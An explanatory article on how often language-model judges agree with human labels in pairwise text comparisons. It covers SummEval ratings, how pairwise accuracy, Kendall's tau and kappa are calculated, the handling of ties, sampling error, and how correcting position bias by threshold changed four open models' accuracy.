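# How often language-model judges agree with people in pairwise comparisons, and what debiasing changes

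## Language models as judges of two texts

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to evaluate texts, usually ones written by other language models. It can score a single text, or it can read two and name the better one, which is called pairwise comparison. According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), developers use pairwise comparison more than any other format when they compare models or collect feedback for training them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice of using LLMs to evaluate texts its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and was an early systematic study of it. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes LLM-as-a-judge as the default way to assess text quality at scale.

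Researchers use language models as judges mainly to save money and time. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), judging 1,600 summaries with ChatGPT cost about $3.20, and human raters would have cost an estimated 10 to 20 times as much. Comparing texts in pairs widens the gap, because even a few texts make many pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test with 650 questions and 15 pairs of answers to each, and estimates that repeating it with human experts would cost about $82,000 and take about 100 days. Older automatic measures are also cheap, but they count the words a text shares with a reference answer, and open-ended questions have no single reference answer.

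A language-model judge is useful only if its verdicts match the ones people would give. Researchers therefore check each verdict against a human label, which is a person's verdict on the same pair of texts.

### The prompt and the verdict

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, used prompts about as short as a pairwise prompt can be. Adapted to coherence, one of them looks like this:

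```
(the news article)

Summary A: (one summary)
Summary B: (another summary)

Which summary is more coherent, Summary A or Summary B?
```

The researcher changes one word to ask about fluency instead. Zheng and colleagues wrote a much longer prompt for comparing chatbot answers. They instruct the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, give a short explanation, and only then answer A, B, or C for a tie. They also instruct it to ignore the order and length of the answers, but their own tests showed that both still affected its judgments.

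Whether the judge can declare a tie affects how agreements are later counted. A protocol without ties, like the short prompt above, is a forced choice. Some prompts allow ties but restrict them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), for example, reserves them for responses that the judge truly cannot tell apart.

The most informative way to read a verdict skips the written answer altogether. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After the short prompt, some of that probability falls on "Summary A", some on "Summary B", and the rest on continuations that answer nothing. Liusie and colleagues kept the two labels and rescaled them:

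$$p = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

If the model gives 0.30 to "Summary A" and 0.10 to "Summary B", then p is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75, and the verdict is A because p is above one half. A p of 0.51 would give the same verdict, so a written answer doesn't show how strongly the model favours A. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which uses the same ratio for yes/no verdicts, calls a single sampled answer a "one-bit degradation" of it. The lost information can be useful. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), averaging the possible judgements, weighted by their probabilities, beat taking the most likely one in 92 of 120 cases.

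Obtaining p is difficult. Qi and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models returned no token probabilities, and OpenAI's reasoning models returned none when reasoning was switched on. Even when a probability is available, it can be useless. When Qi and colleagues had judges answer in JSON, a rigid machine-readable format, at least 99.4% of the answer probabilities were above 0.999. For judges that reason in text first, *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) suggests this happens because the model has already committed to a decision in its reasoning, and the verdict token only repeats it. So p is most informative when the prompt asks for the label immediately, as the short prompt does.

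A researcher without access to a model's probabilities can ask the same question K times and use the share of answers that pick the first text. Seven "A" answers out of ten give an estimate of 0.7. Repeating the question also shows how much a single answer can depend on chance. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, put each of 29 comparisons to two small OpenAI models 50 times, and on average 13.6% of the answers departed from the majority verdict. A few comparisons that came close to coin flips raised this average; the median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality and also shuffled the order of the texts between trials, so some of the variation may come from the order rather than chance. On these pairs, it took a majority vote of 11 answers, on average, to match the 50-answer verdict 95% of the time.

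### Asking for a score instead

The alternative is to show the judge one text at a time and ask for a score, often from 1 to 10. The higher score can then decide a pairwise comparison, as *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) does with scores from 1 to 5. Scoring requires far fewer judgments when there are many texts. Sixteen summaries need 16 scores but 120 pairwise comparisons, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

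Language models' scores tend to cluster, so two texts of different quality can easily get the same score. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate summaries from 1 to 100. Most of the ratings fell between 70 and 100, with far more 90s and 95s than 92s, and the models rarely gave one below 60.

Scoring worked even less well with small models. Liusie and colleagues used FlanT5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, to rank summaries by coherence, first from scores and then from pairwise comparisons. They measured how well each ranking matched human ratings, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Scores reached about 0.15 and comparisons 0.51. The model's small size probably explains much of this gap, since ChatGPT's scores, from a more detailed prompt, reached 0.45 on the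 same task.

One weakness of pairwise comparison is that a verdict doesn't show how large the difference is. When Yagubyan's two judges scored the texts separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but both still named winners when asked to compare the texts.

### Where the human labels come from

Some human labels start as ratings. The best-known collection, and the running example in what follows, is SummEval. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, took 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and collected a summary of each from 16 automatic systems, 1,600 summaries in all. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four quality dimensions:

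- **Coherence**: do the sentences build on one another into an organised whole, or are they a heap of facts?
- **Consistency**: does the article support everything in the summary?
- **Fluency**: is each sentence, taken alone, grammatical and cleanly written?
- **Relevance**: does the summary keep what is important in the article and leave out the rest?

To turn ratings into pairs, a researcher takes two summaries of the same article and compares their ratings on one dimension. The summary with the higher rating is the preferred text. If the ratings are equal, the pair has no preferred text.

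Two of the summaries that Fabbri and colleagues print show how this works. Both concern a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace. One has the incident "caught on a manhole cover", which is well-formed nonsense. The other has it "caught on camera camera camera", which is true but badly written. These are the average ratings, with the label that follows from them:

| Dimension | Experts: "manhole" | Experts: "camera" | Expert label | Crowd: "manhole" | Crowd: "camera" | Crowd label |
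| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 2.7 | 3.3 | camera | 3.2 | 3.0 | manhole |
| Consistency | 2.0 | 5.0 | camera | 3.4 | 3.2 | manhole |
| Fluency | 4.7 | 1.7 | manhole | 3.4 | 2.8 | manhole |
| Relevance | 3.7 | 4.3 | camera | 4.0 | 3.2 | manhole |

The crowd gives the same label on all four dimensions, while the experts' label varies by dimension. The two groups contradict each other on three of the four, so a judge that agreed perfectly with one group would disagree with the other on those three.

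This pair is fairly typical, since Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the two groups' average scores across the whole collection. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how closely each group's ratings on one dimension match its ratings on another, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The average was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. The crowd workers seem to have rated their general impression of a summary on all four dimensions, so Haldar and colleagues took the median expert rating as the truth.

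In the first round of expert ratings, the three experts agreed with one another less than the crowd workers did (0.41 against 0.49 on a similar coefficient). Fabbri and colleagues then showed the experts each other's scores and had them revisit those that differed widely, and agreement rose to 0.71. They encouraged the experts to stay critical, but acknowledged that the process could pull scores towards the average.

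Other human labels come from people who read two answers and choose one. Zheng and colleagues collected such choices for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on six models' answers to them. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors asked two anonymous models their own question and voted for the reply they preferred. It collected about 30,000 votes in the first month.

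A person who chooses directly between two texts answers the same question as a pairwise judge, so their choices can be compared without any arithmetic. But the vote usually records only an overall preference, not whether the voter liked an answer because it was accurate or because it was pleasant to read.

### Biases, and what removing one might reveal

A judge can disagree with the human label because the two texts are hard to tell apart or because something irrelevant influenced the verdict. Three irrelevant influences recur in research on pairwise judges.

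Position bias is a tendency to favour the text shown first, or the one shown second, whatever its content. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, once in each order. Both times it preferred the answer shown first and justified the choice by saying that answer was more detailed and covered a wider range of topics.

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer or more elaborate text beyond what its quality warrants. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests for it in judges that handle images as well as text by pairing a response with a wordier version that has the same meaning. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the strength of this bias differs between model families. A correction tuned on one company's models may therefore not work on another's.

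Style bias is a preference for formatting, such as headings and bullet points, when the content is the same. The term's meaning varies, however. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), for instance, uses it to mean a preference for a confident tone.

Debiasing means changing the prompt, the verdicts or the scores to try to remove such a bias from the judge's choices. Examples include telling the judge to ignore length, asking about each pair in both orders, and moving the value of p at which "first is better" becomes the verdict.

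Reducing a judge's bias does not necessarily make it a better judge, as an invented example shows. Suppose a judge sees one pair of texts in both orders and gives a probability p that the first text is better. Its p is 0.80 when the better text comes first and 0.65 when it comes second. With a cut-off of 0.5, it picks the first text both times and is wrong once. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 makes both verdicts right. A second judge whose p is 0.72 in either order gives the same verdicts at the 0.5 cut-off, but no cut-off can make both of them right, because its p does not depend on which text comes first.

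Nobody could distinguish these judges by their verdicts alone. If a judge agrees with people more often after researchers remove a bias, what did its earlier errors consist of?

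## How pairwise accuracy is calculated

Researchers usually measure a judge's errors by pairwise accuracy. For pairs where the human label marks one text as better, this is the share of the judge's verdicts that pick that text. The same verdicts can give an accuracy of 40% or 83%, depending on several choices the researcher makes in the calculation.

### From ratings to a percentage

For SummEval the calculation goes like this:

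1. Form all 120 pairs of one article's 16 summaries.
2. Derive each pair's human label from the average expert ratings on one quality dimension.
3. Drop the pairs with equal ratings.
4. Show each remaining pair to the judge in both orders. If no pair were tied, this would give 24,000 verdicts for the 100 articles.
5. Count the correct verdicts and divide:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{verdicts that pick the higher-rated text}}{\text{all verdicts on pairs with unequal ratings}}$$

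Liusie and colleagues follow this rule on SummEval, counting only the pairs whose human scores differ.

A smaller case is easier to follow. Suppose an article has four summaries with average coherence ratings of 4.67 (A), 4.00 (B), 4.00 (C) and 2.33 (D). They form six pairs. B and C are tied, which leaves five pairs and ten verdicts. An invented judge, which leans towards whichever text comes first, might do this:

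| Pair | Preferred text | Rating gap | Preferred text shown first | Preferred text shown second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A | 0.67 | right | wrong |
| A and C | A | 0.67 | right | wrong |
| A and D | A | 2.33 | right | right |
| B and D | B | 1.67 | right | right |
| C and D | C | 1.67 | right | wrong |

Seven of the ten verdicts are right, so the judge's accuracy is 70%.

Three of the five pairs are order flips, meaning the judge picks the same slot in both orders. A flip always produces one right verdict and one wrong one. Accuracy over both orders is therefore the share of pairs the judge gets right twice plus half the share it flips on, here 40% + 60%/2 = 70%.

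Showing each pair only once halves the number of judgments, but the score then depends on the order. This judge would score 100% if the preferred text always came first and 40% if it always came second. Choosing the order at random gives 70% on average, though a single run over five pairs could score anywhere from 40% to 100%.

Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, define two accuracies for this reason. The first scores each pair in one randomly chosen order. The second counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the preferred text in both orders, which would give 40% here. A judge that chooses at random each time would score 50% on the first accuracy and 25% on the second, while a judge that always picks whichever text comes first would score 50% and 0%. A reported figure of 40% could therefore be well above chance or well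 below it, depending on which accuracy the paper uses.

### Rank correlation and kappa

Many papers report a rank correlation instead of an accuracy. If ties are out of the picture, one converts directly into the other. Let C be the number of concordant verdicts, which agree with the human ordering, and D the number of discordant ones. Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation, is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

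Accuracy is C/(C + D), and the share of wrong verdicts, D/(C + D), is 1 minus that. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\tau = \text{accuracy} - (1 - \text{accuracy}) = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) gives this derivation for comparisons between translation systems. An accuracy of 50%, which is chance, corresponds to a tau of 0, and the invented judge's 70% corresponds to 0.40. These last two figures describe the same result, although a correlation of 0.40 sounds much worse than an accuracy of 70%.

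The conversion doesn't work for other versions of tau, which leave ties in the denominator, or for Spearman's correlation. Liusie and colleagues' coherence figures for FlanT5-3B, 0.15 and 0.51, are Spearman correlations, so this formula can't convert them to accuracies.

Cohen's kappa is another way to correct for chance. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement two raters would reach if each kept giving the same answers equally often but assigned them at random:

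$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

When the judge must pick a winner and sees every pair in both orders, kappa gives no information beyond accuracy. The text people preferred is in the first slot exactly half the time, so chance agreement is 50% however strongly the judge favours one slot. Kappa is therefore (accuracy − 0.5)/0.5, which equals 2 × accuracy − 1.

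Kappa becomes necessary when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose people compare a new model with an old one on 100 questions and prefer the new model's answer on 90. A judge that always picks the new model agrees with them 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0. A judge that picks the new model 90 times, and also agrees with people on 90 questions, has a chance agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and a kappa of 0.44. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports both kappa and raw agreement because, where one model wins most of the paper's comparisons, kappa can be low although raw agreement is high.

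Allowing ties also changes the level of agreement expected by chance. If people and the judge each answer "first" 40% of the time, "second" 40% and "tie" 20%, they would agree by chance on 36% of pairs. An agreement of 66% would then give a kappa of 0.47, compared with 0.32 if ties were not allowed and both chose "first" and "second" equally often.

### Ties and near-ties

Step 3, which drops the ties, can remove a large part of the data. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024), human ratings on a fixed scale tied on 55.7% of pairs on average. Ties are similarly common in machine translation, where researchers have argued over tie rules for more than a decade. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found in *Ties Matter* that expert ratings of translations for three language pairs tied in 42% to 53% of comparisons, mostly because neither translation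 contained an error.

Keeping the ties lowers a forced-choice judge's accuracy even though its verdicts on the other pairs stay the same. In the example, B and C would add two verdicts that cannot be right, and accuracy would fall from 7/10 to 7/12, or 58%. Counting each of those verdicts as half right gives 8/12, or 67%. Without that half credit, a forced-choice judge can score at most 1 − t, where t is the share of pairs that people rate as equal. If 53% of pairs are tied, the maximum is 47%, while a judge that always answered "tie" would score 53%.

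If a judge can declare ties, leaving out the pairs that people tie discards useful information about whether the judge ties them too. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag illustrate this with six texts that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic metric (a program that scores texts) gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it matches all the ties but reverses the top two texts. Another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it orders the last three correctly but gives different scores to the four equal texts. On the nine pairs that people don't tie, the first metric scores 89% and the second scores 100%. Over all 15 pairs, with credit for matching ties, they score 93% and 60%.

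That second calculation gives the agreement rate, the share of verdicts identical to the human label when "tie" is an allowed answer. Many metrics give decimal scores that almost never match exactly, so Deutsch, Foster and Freitag add a step called tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a cut-off chosen to maximise agreement on the test data. (A researcher with access to a judge's probability p could do the same with values near 0.5.) Even with tie calibration, the best metric on their English–German data reached 60.5%, while always answering "tie" got 53.4%. The cut-off also didn't carry over well between two years of Chinese–English data, which had very different shares of ties. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites later work that found tie calibration unreliable. For a forced-choice judge, dropping the human ties seems more sensible, as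 long as the researcher reports how many there were.

The calculation also needs a rule for ties declared by the judge. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, compares three LLM judges with one another. Each pair of judges gave identical answers on 66% to 76% of items with ties included, and the same verdicts give 82% to 91% when items that either judge called a tie are left out. Leaving out a judge's ties removes pairs that are hard for it to decide, so a judge that often declares ties can score well even if it picks a winner too rarely to be useful.

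*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports an extreme case of ties affecting measured accuracy. GPT-5 scored chatbot answers one at a time, and about two thirds of the comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. The dataset's reference scores determined which answer was better. On pairs without a tie, GPT-5 gave that answer the higher score 67.6% of the time. Counting unresolved ties as half right lowered accuracy to 55.2%. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 compared the answers directly and declared a tie on only 3.9%, so including ties lowered accuracy only slightly, from 81.1% to 80.6%.

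Some researchers also drop pairs whose ratings are almost equal. In the example, removing every pair less than one point apart leaves the three pairs that include D, and the judge gets five of six verdicts right, or 83%. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) compared human and automatic rankings of 3,344 pairs of translation systems. The best metric, COMET, agreed with people on 83.4% of all the pairs, 96.5% of the 1,717 pairs whose human scores differed significantly, and 99.2% of the 1,176 pairs that passed the strictest significance test.

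Dropping near-ties makes sense because their labels are the least trustworthy. In SummEval, if one expert changes one rating by one point, the average moves by a third of a point, which is enough to create or break many ties. But these pairs are also hard to judge, so dropping them makes the test easier. GPT-5's accuracy in direct comparisons ranged from 66.3% on pairs with small gaps in the reference score to 94.1% on pairs with large ones, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of gaps.

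### Pooling, averaging and whole systems

With 100 articles, a researcher can calculate one accuracy from all the verdicts pooled together, or calculate an accuracy for each article and average them. The results differ because ties leave some articles with fewer usable pairs than others, and pooling gives those articles less weight while averaging weights all articles equally. If a judge is right on 60% of verdicts for an article with 100 usable pairs, and on 90% for an article with 20, the pooled accuracy is 65% and the average is 75%. The gap can be substantial if the articles with few usable pairs are also unusual in other ways.

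An article whose ratings are all equal has no usable pairs, so it drops out of the average. This is harmless if it drops out for every judge, but Deutsch, Foster and Freitag found a case where the exclusions differed between metrics. One common version of tau is undefined when a metric gives every translation in a group the same score, and the average leaves that group out. MaTESe, a metric that produces many ties, had a correlation of 0.281 over 773 source sentences, while Metric-X had 0.270 over 1,133. On the 773 sentences that counted for MaTESe, Metric-X scored higher, at 0.296. Comparing two judges, or one judge before and after a correction, therefore requires using the same pairs in both cases.

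Another kind of pooling calculates one correlation across answers to different prompts. This usually gives a higher number, because some prompts get better answers than others from every model, and a judge's correlation rises if its scores reflect that difference. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. A pairwise judge compares answers to the same prompt, so only the within-prompt correlation is comparable to its accuracy.

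Pairwise accuracy can also be calculated for whole systems instead of individual outputs. Kocmi and colleagues averaged each translation system's scores over a test set, then checked whether the metric and the human raters put the same system ahead. For SummEval, this would mean comparing 120 pairs of systems in total, instead of 120 pairs of summaries for every article. Averaging cancels much of the noise in single verdicts. Suppose people prefer system X's summary to system Y's on each of 100 articles, and a judge independently has a 60% chance of picking X's summary each time. The majority of its verdicts will favour X about 97% of the time. A judge can therefore rank systems well even if it often picks the wrong summary from a particular pair.

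Accuracy over systems is also coarse. Fourteen systems form 91 pairs, and Thompson and colleagues found that 21 metrics tested on such a set had only 11 different accuracies among them. They proposed soft pairwise accuracy, which gives partial credit instead of marking each pair right or wrong. For each pair of systems, they calculate one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores. A p-value near 0 means one system is clearly better, near 1 means the other is, and near 0.5 means they are hard to separate. The credit is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values. If the human scores clearly favor one system (0.01) and the metric's scores slightly favor it (0.40), ordinary accuracy gives full credit and soft pairwise accuracy gives 0.61.

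### Sampling error

SummEval's 24,000 possible verdicts suggest great precision. Suppose 20,000 remain after dropping ties and the judge gets 70% right. The textbook standard error for a proportion is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20{,}000}} = 0.0032$$

which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.6 percentage points. This is far too narrow, because the formula assumes that the verdicts are independent.

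The verdicts aren't independent, since each summary takes part in 15 pairs and so in 30 verdicts. If the judge overlooks a muddled sentence in one summary, it will probably overrate that summary in many of those comparisons. An error in a summary's human rating also affects many comparisons. Summaries of the same article share whatever makes the article hard to judge, and the two orders of a pair contain the same two texts. In the worst case, all the verdicts on an article would be right or wrong together, and the data would amount to 100 independent observations, with an interval of about ±9 points. The actual interval lies somewhere between that and the one for fully independent verdicts.

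A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in an accuracy figure by resampling articles, a form of bootstrapping. The researcher draws 100 articles at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time an article is drawn, all the verdicts on it are included. The researcher calculates the accuracy, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* resamples 5,000 prompts in this way and reports an interval of 66.3% to 68.9% around its figure of 67.6%.

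Such an interval covers new articles but not new summarisation systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested how much this matters. They split SummEval's articles and systems into halves, calculated a 95% interval for a metric's correlation with human ratings on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other. Over 1,000 random splits, intervals from resampling articles alone contained it 73% of the time. Resampling both articles and systems raised this to 93%. Some shortfall from 95% is expected because the second half has its own sampling error. Even a correct 95% interval would contain an equally precise second estimate only about 83% of the time, but 73% is still too low. Resampling articles alone is adequate for a claim about these 16 systems, but a claim about summaries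 in general requires resampling systems too.

The intervals for whole systems are even wider. ROUGE-2 is a metric that counts the pairs of adjacent words a summary shares with a reference. Deutsch, Dror and Roth calculated an interval for its tau on SummEval from −0.09 to 0.84, which means ROUGE-2 might put the wrong system ahead in anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs.

A correction can reliably change a judge's accuracy even when the confidence intervals before and after it overlap. The judge sees the same pairs both times, and an article that is hard before the correction is usually hard after it, so much of the variation cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. To measure the change, the researcher can calculate both accuracies from the same articles in each resample and record the difference.

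### The limit set by noisy labels

More data shrinks the sampling error, but it doesn't repair wrong labels. Suppose that one text in each pair really is better, that the human label names it with probability h, and that the judge picks it with probability a. If their errors are independent, judge and label agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a h + (1 - a)(1 - h)$$

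With labels that are right 85% of the time, a perfect judge scores 85%. A judge that is right 80% of the time scores 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71. The relation is simpler on the scale of tau, where the two quantities multiply:

$$2 \times \text{measured accuracy} - 1 = (2a - 1)(2h - 1)$$

Wei and colleagues use the same algebra for a judge that randomly reverses some of its own verdicts. Noisy labels also make improvements look smaller. If h is 0.85, then 2h − 1 is 0.70, and a correction that makes the judge right on ten more pairs in a hundred raises its measured accuracy by only seven percentage points.

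Under these assumptions, a judge can agree with a human rater more often than two human raters agree with each other, so the human agreement rate is not the ceiling people often take it to be. Two raters who are each right 85% of the time agree with each other on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs, while a perfect judge would agree with either of them on 85%. Combining raters raises the ceiling further, because the majority of three such raters is right about 94% of the time if they err independently. SummEval's experts saw one another's scores before revising their own, so their errors are probably not independent, and averaging their scores likely helps less.

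Some automatic metrics outscored people in a machine translation study, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025). Dilanni and Deutsch took English–German translations that annotators had rated in three separate rounds and used the original ratings as the truth. By the version of accuracy that gives credit for ties, the two later rounds ranked fifth and eighth, behind several automatic metrics. When they correlated the sizes of the rating differences instead, the human rounds ranked first and second. Accuracy counts small rating differences as much as large ones, and people seem to disagree mainly about the small ones.

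A single value of h is a simplification because the reliability of labels varies. Labels are close to random on near-ties and very reliable on large gaps. Reliability also varies by quality dimension: Fabbri and colleagues report that even after the second round, the experts disagreed most about relevance and coherence. Some pairs may have no better text. If 60% of readers prefer one summary and 40% the other, no judge can agree with a randomly chosen reader more than 60% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) models this by giving each pair a distribution of possible verdicts. Each rater draws a verdict from it, and a separate table for each rater gives the chances that they record that verdict as a win, a loss or a tie.

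The assumption of independent errors matters most for debiasing. If raters and judge both overrate long texts, they will make the same mistakes on some pairs, and the judge's measured accuracy can exceed the formula's ceiling. Removing the judge's preference for length would then make it right more often but lower its measured accuracy.

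## The SummEval experiment: accuracy before and after correcting for position

In a July 2023 study, Liusie and colleagues measured the pairwise accuracy of four LLM judges on SummEval before and after adjusting each judge so that the first and second positions won equally often. The judges were small open models: Google's FlanT5 with 3 and 11 billion parameters, and the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion. They expected models with more than 100 billion parameters to do better, but the cost of so many comparisons kept them to open models.

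Each judge compared all 120 pairs of an article's summaries in both orders. With 100 articles, four quality dimensions and two wordings of the prompt, that makes 192,000 comparisons per judge. Liusie and colleagues kept both prompts plain and didn't search for wordings that worked especially well. Before correction, the first summary won if p, the judge's probability that it was better, was above 0.5.

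Showing each pair in both orders also makes position bias easy to measure. Each summary appears first as often as it appears second, so a judge that responds only to the texts will pick the first summary in half of its comparisons, regardless of which summaries are better. Any other share indicates position bias, and researchers can calculate that share without human ratings.

### Threshold correction

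The correction starts from the share of comparisons that the first slot wins:

$$\bar{P}(A) = \frac{\text{comparisons with } p > 0.5}{\text{all comparisons}}$$

(The bar distinguishes this share, taken over a whole dataset, from the probability P(A) of a single label.) If the share is not one half, a weight α shifts every p in the same direction:

$$p' = \frac{\alpha\,p}{\alpha\,p + (1 - p)}$$

An α of 1 changes nothing, a larger α favours the first slot, and a smaller one favours the second. Liusie and colleagues look for the α at which p′ exceeds 0.5 in exactly half of the comparisons.

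Reweighting p in this way is the same as keeping the original p and moving the cut-off. The adjusted p′ is above 0.5 when αp is greater than 1 − p, which happens when

$$p > \tau = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha}$$

The correction therefore has one parameter, the threshold τ. Half of the values of p must lie above it, so τ is their median.

Suppose a judge compares three pairs in both orders and its six values of p are 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60. The first slot wins one of the six comparisons with a threshold of 0.5, and three with any threshold between 0.25 and 0.40, such as the τ of 1/3 given by an α of 2.

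The position correction uses no human labels. It isn't designed to raise accuracy and could even lower it, so any gain comes from information already in the judge's probabilities.

The method comes from earlier work on text classification. A language model that labels film reviews "good" or "bad" may give one of these words a higher probability simply because the word is more common. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, reweighted the labels until their average probabilities were equal. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, this raised a FlanT5 model's average accuracy from 45.2% to 78.5%. The best weights they could find using the correct answers gave 79.4%. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, reweighting raised accuracy from 65.4% to 79.1%, compared with 82.3% for the best weights.

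Showing each pair of summaries in both orders guarantees that the better one comes first exactly half the time, so equal shares for the two positions are the right target. In classification, equal shares are an assumption about the data, and they would be the wrong target for a set of mostly good reviews.

### Accuracy before and after

These are the accuracies on SummEval, in per cent, over pairs whose human ratings differ:

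| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlanT5-3B | 68.6 → 69.8 | 82.0 → 82.1 | 68.2 → 68.8 | 67.2 → 67.8 | 0.6 |
| FlanT5-11B | 61.6 → 66.2 | 70.3 → 76.7 | 60.3 → 65.9 | 63.3 → 67.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 59.6 → 60.3 | 63.8 → 65.7 | 59.6 → 60.4 | 61.0 → 63.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 62.6 → 65.8 | 75.4 → 76.9 | 61.1 → 67.2 | 65.4 → 68.5 | 3.5 |

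All 16 accuracies rose after the correction for position, by between 0.1 and 6.4 percentage points. The table has no confidence intervals, so the smallest gains may be noise. FlanT5-11B's gains of four to six points are less likely to be noise, since they appear on every dimension and come from the same comparisons before and after the correction.

Consistency is the easiest dimension for all four judges, both before and after the correction. On the other three, no judge reached 70%.

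The gains follow the position bias closely. This table gives the share of comparisons that the first slot won before the correction, with the first prompt and then the second:

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlanT5-3B | 0.37, 0.43 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.44 |
| FlanT5-11B | 0.18, 0.24 | 0.20, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.17 | 0.23, 0.26 |
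| Llama2-7B | 0.41, 0.68 | 0.17, 0.56 | 0.26, 0.48 | 0.18, 0.45 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.31, 0.29 | 0.37, 0.30 | 0.18, 0.19 | 0.32, 0.26 |

FlanT5-11B is the furthest from 0.5 on average and gained the most. FlanT5-3B is the closest and gained the least. Across the 16 combinations of judge and dimension, the distance from 0.5, averaged over the two prompts, has a correlation of about 0.94 with the gain in accuracy. (The paper's appendix prints slightly different shares for consistency and fluency. With those, the correlation is 0.91.)

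The paper's text gets the direction of the bias wrong. It says that some set-ups chose the first option 80% of the time, but the highest share for the first option in the table is 0.68, and the second option won more often in 30 of the 32 cells. The 80% probably refers to the second option, which FlanT5-11B chose in about 80% of comparisons. An early draft, *Zero-shot NLG evaluation through Pairware Comparisons with LLMs* (2023), has the direction right and reports that the first response won as little as 10% of the time in some settings. The correction works equally well in either direction.

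The bias also depends on the prompt. When judging consistency, Llama2-7B chose the first summary in 17% of comparisons with one prompt and 56% with the other, although the summaries were the same. A threshold tuned for one wording may therefore be wrong for another.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024) found a similar relation in *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments* when they varied the prompt and kept the judge fixed. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase an instruction many times, gave each version to Llama-3 8B, and plotted agreement with people against the share of comparisons that the first candidate won. Agreement was highest when that share was close to one half and fell on both sides, almost exactly along a parabola.

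### Why position bias costs accuracy

Position bias lowers accuracy even when the judge sees every pair in both orders and each text benefits from the bias once. This happens because the judge sometimes changes its preference when the order is swapped, which always gives one right verdict and one wrong one. Its accuracy on these pairs is 50%, however well it assesses the texts otherwise.

Let c be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same text in both orders, and a its accuracy on those pairs. Then

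$$\text{accuracy} = c\,a + \frac{1 - c}{2}$$

Suppose a judge gives consistent verdicts on half of the pairs and is right on 70% of those. On the other half, its verdict flips when the texts swap positions, so it is right in one of the two orders. Its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 60%. If a correction chooses one text in each flipped pair and is right 70% of the time, accuracy rises to 70%. The ten-point gain comes from the pairs where position had decided the verdict, and the judge needs no new information about the texts to achieve it.

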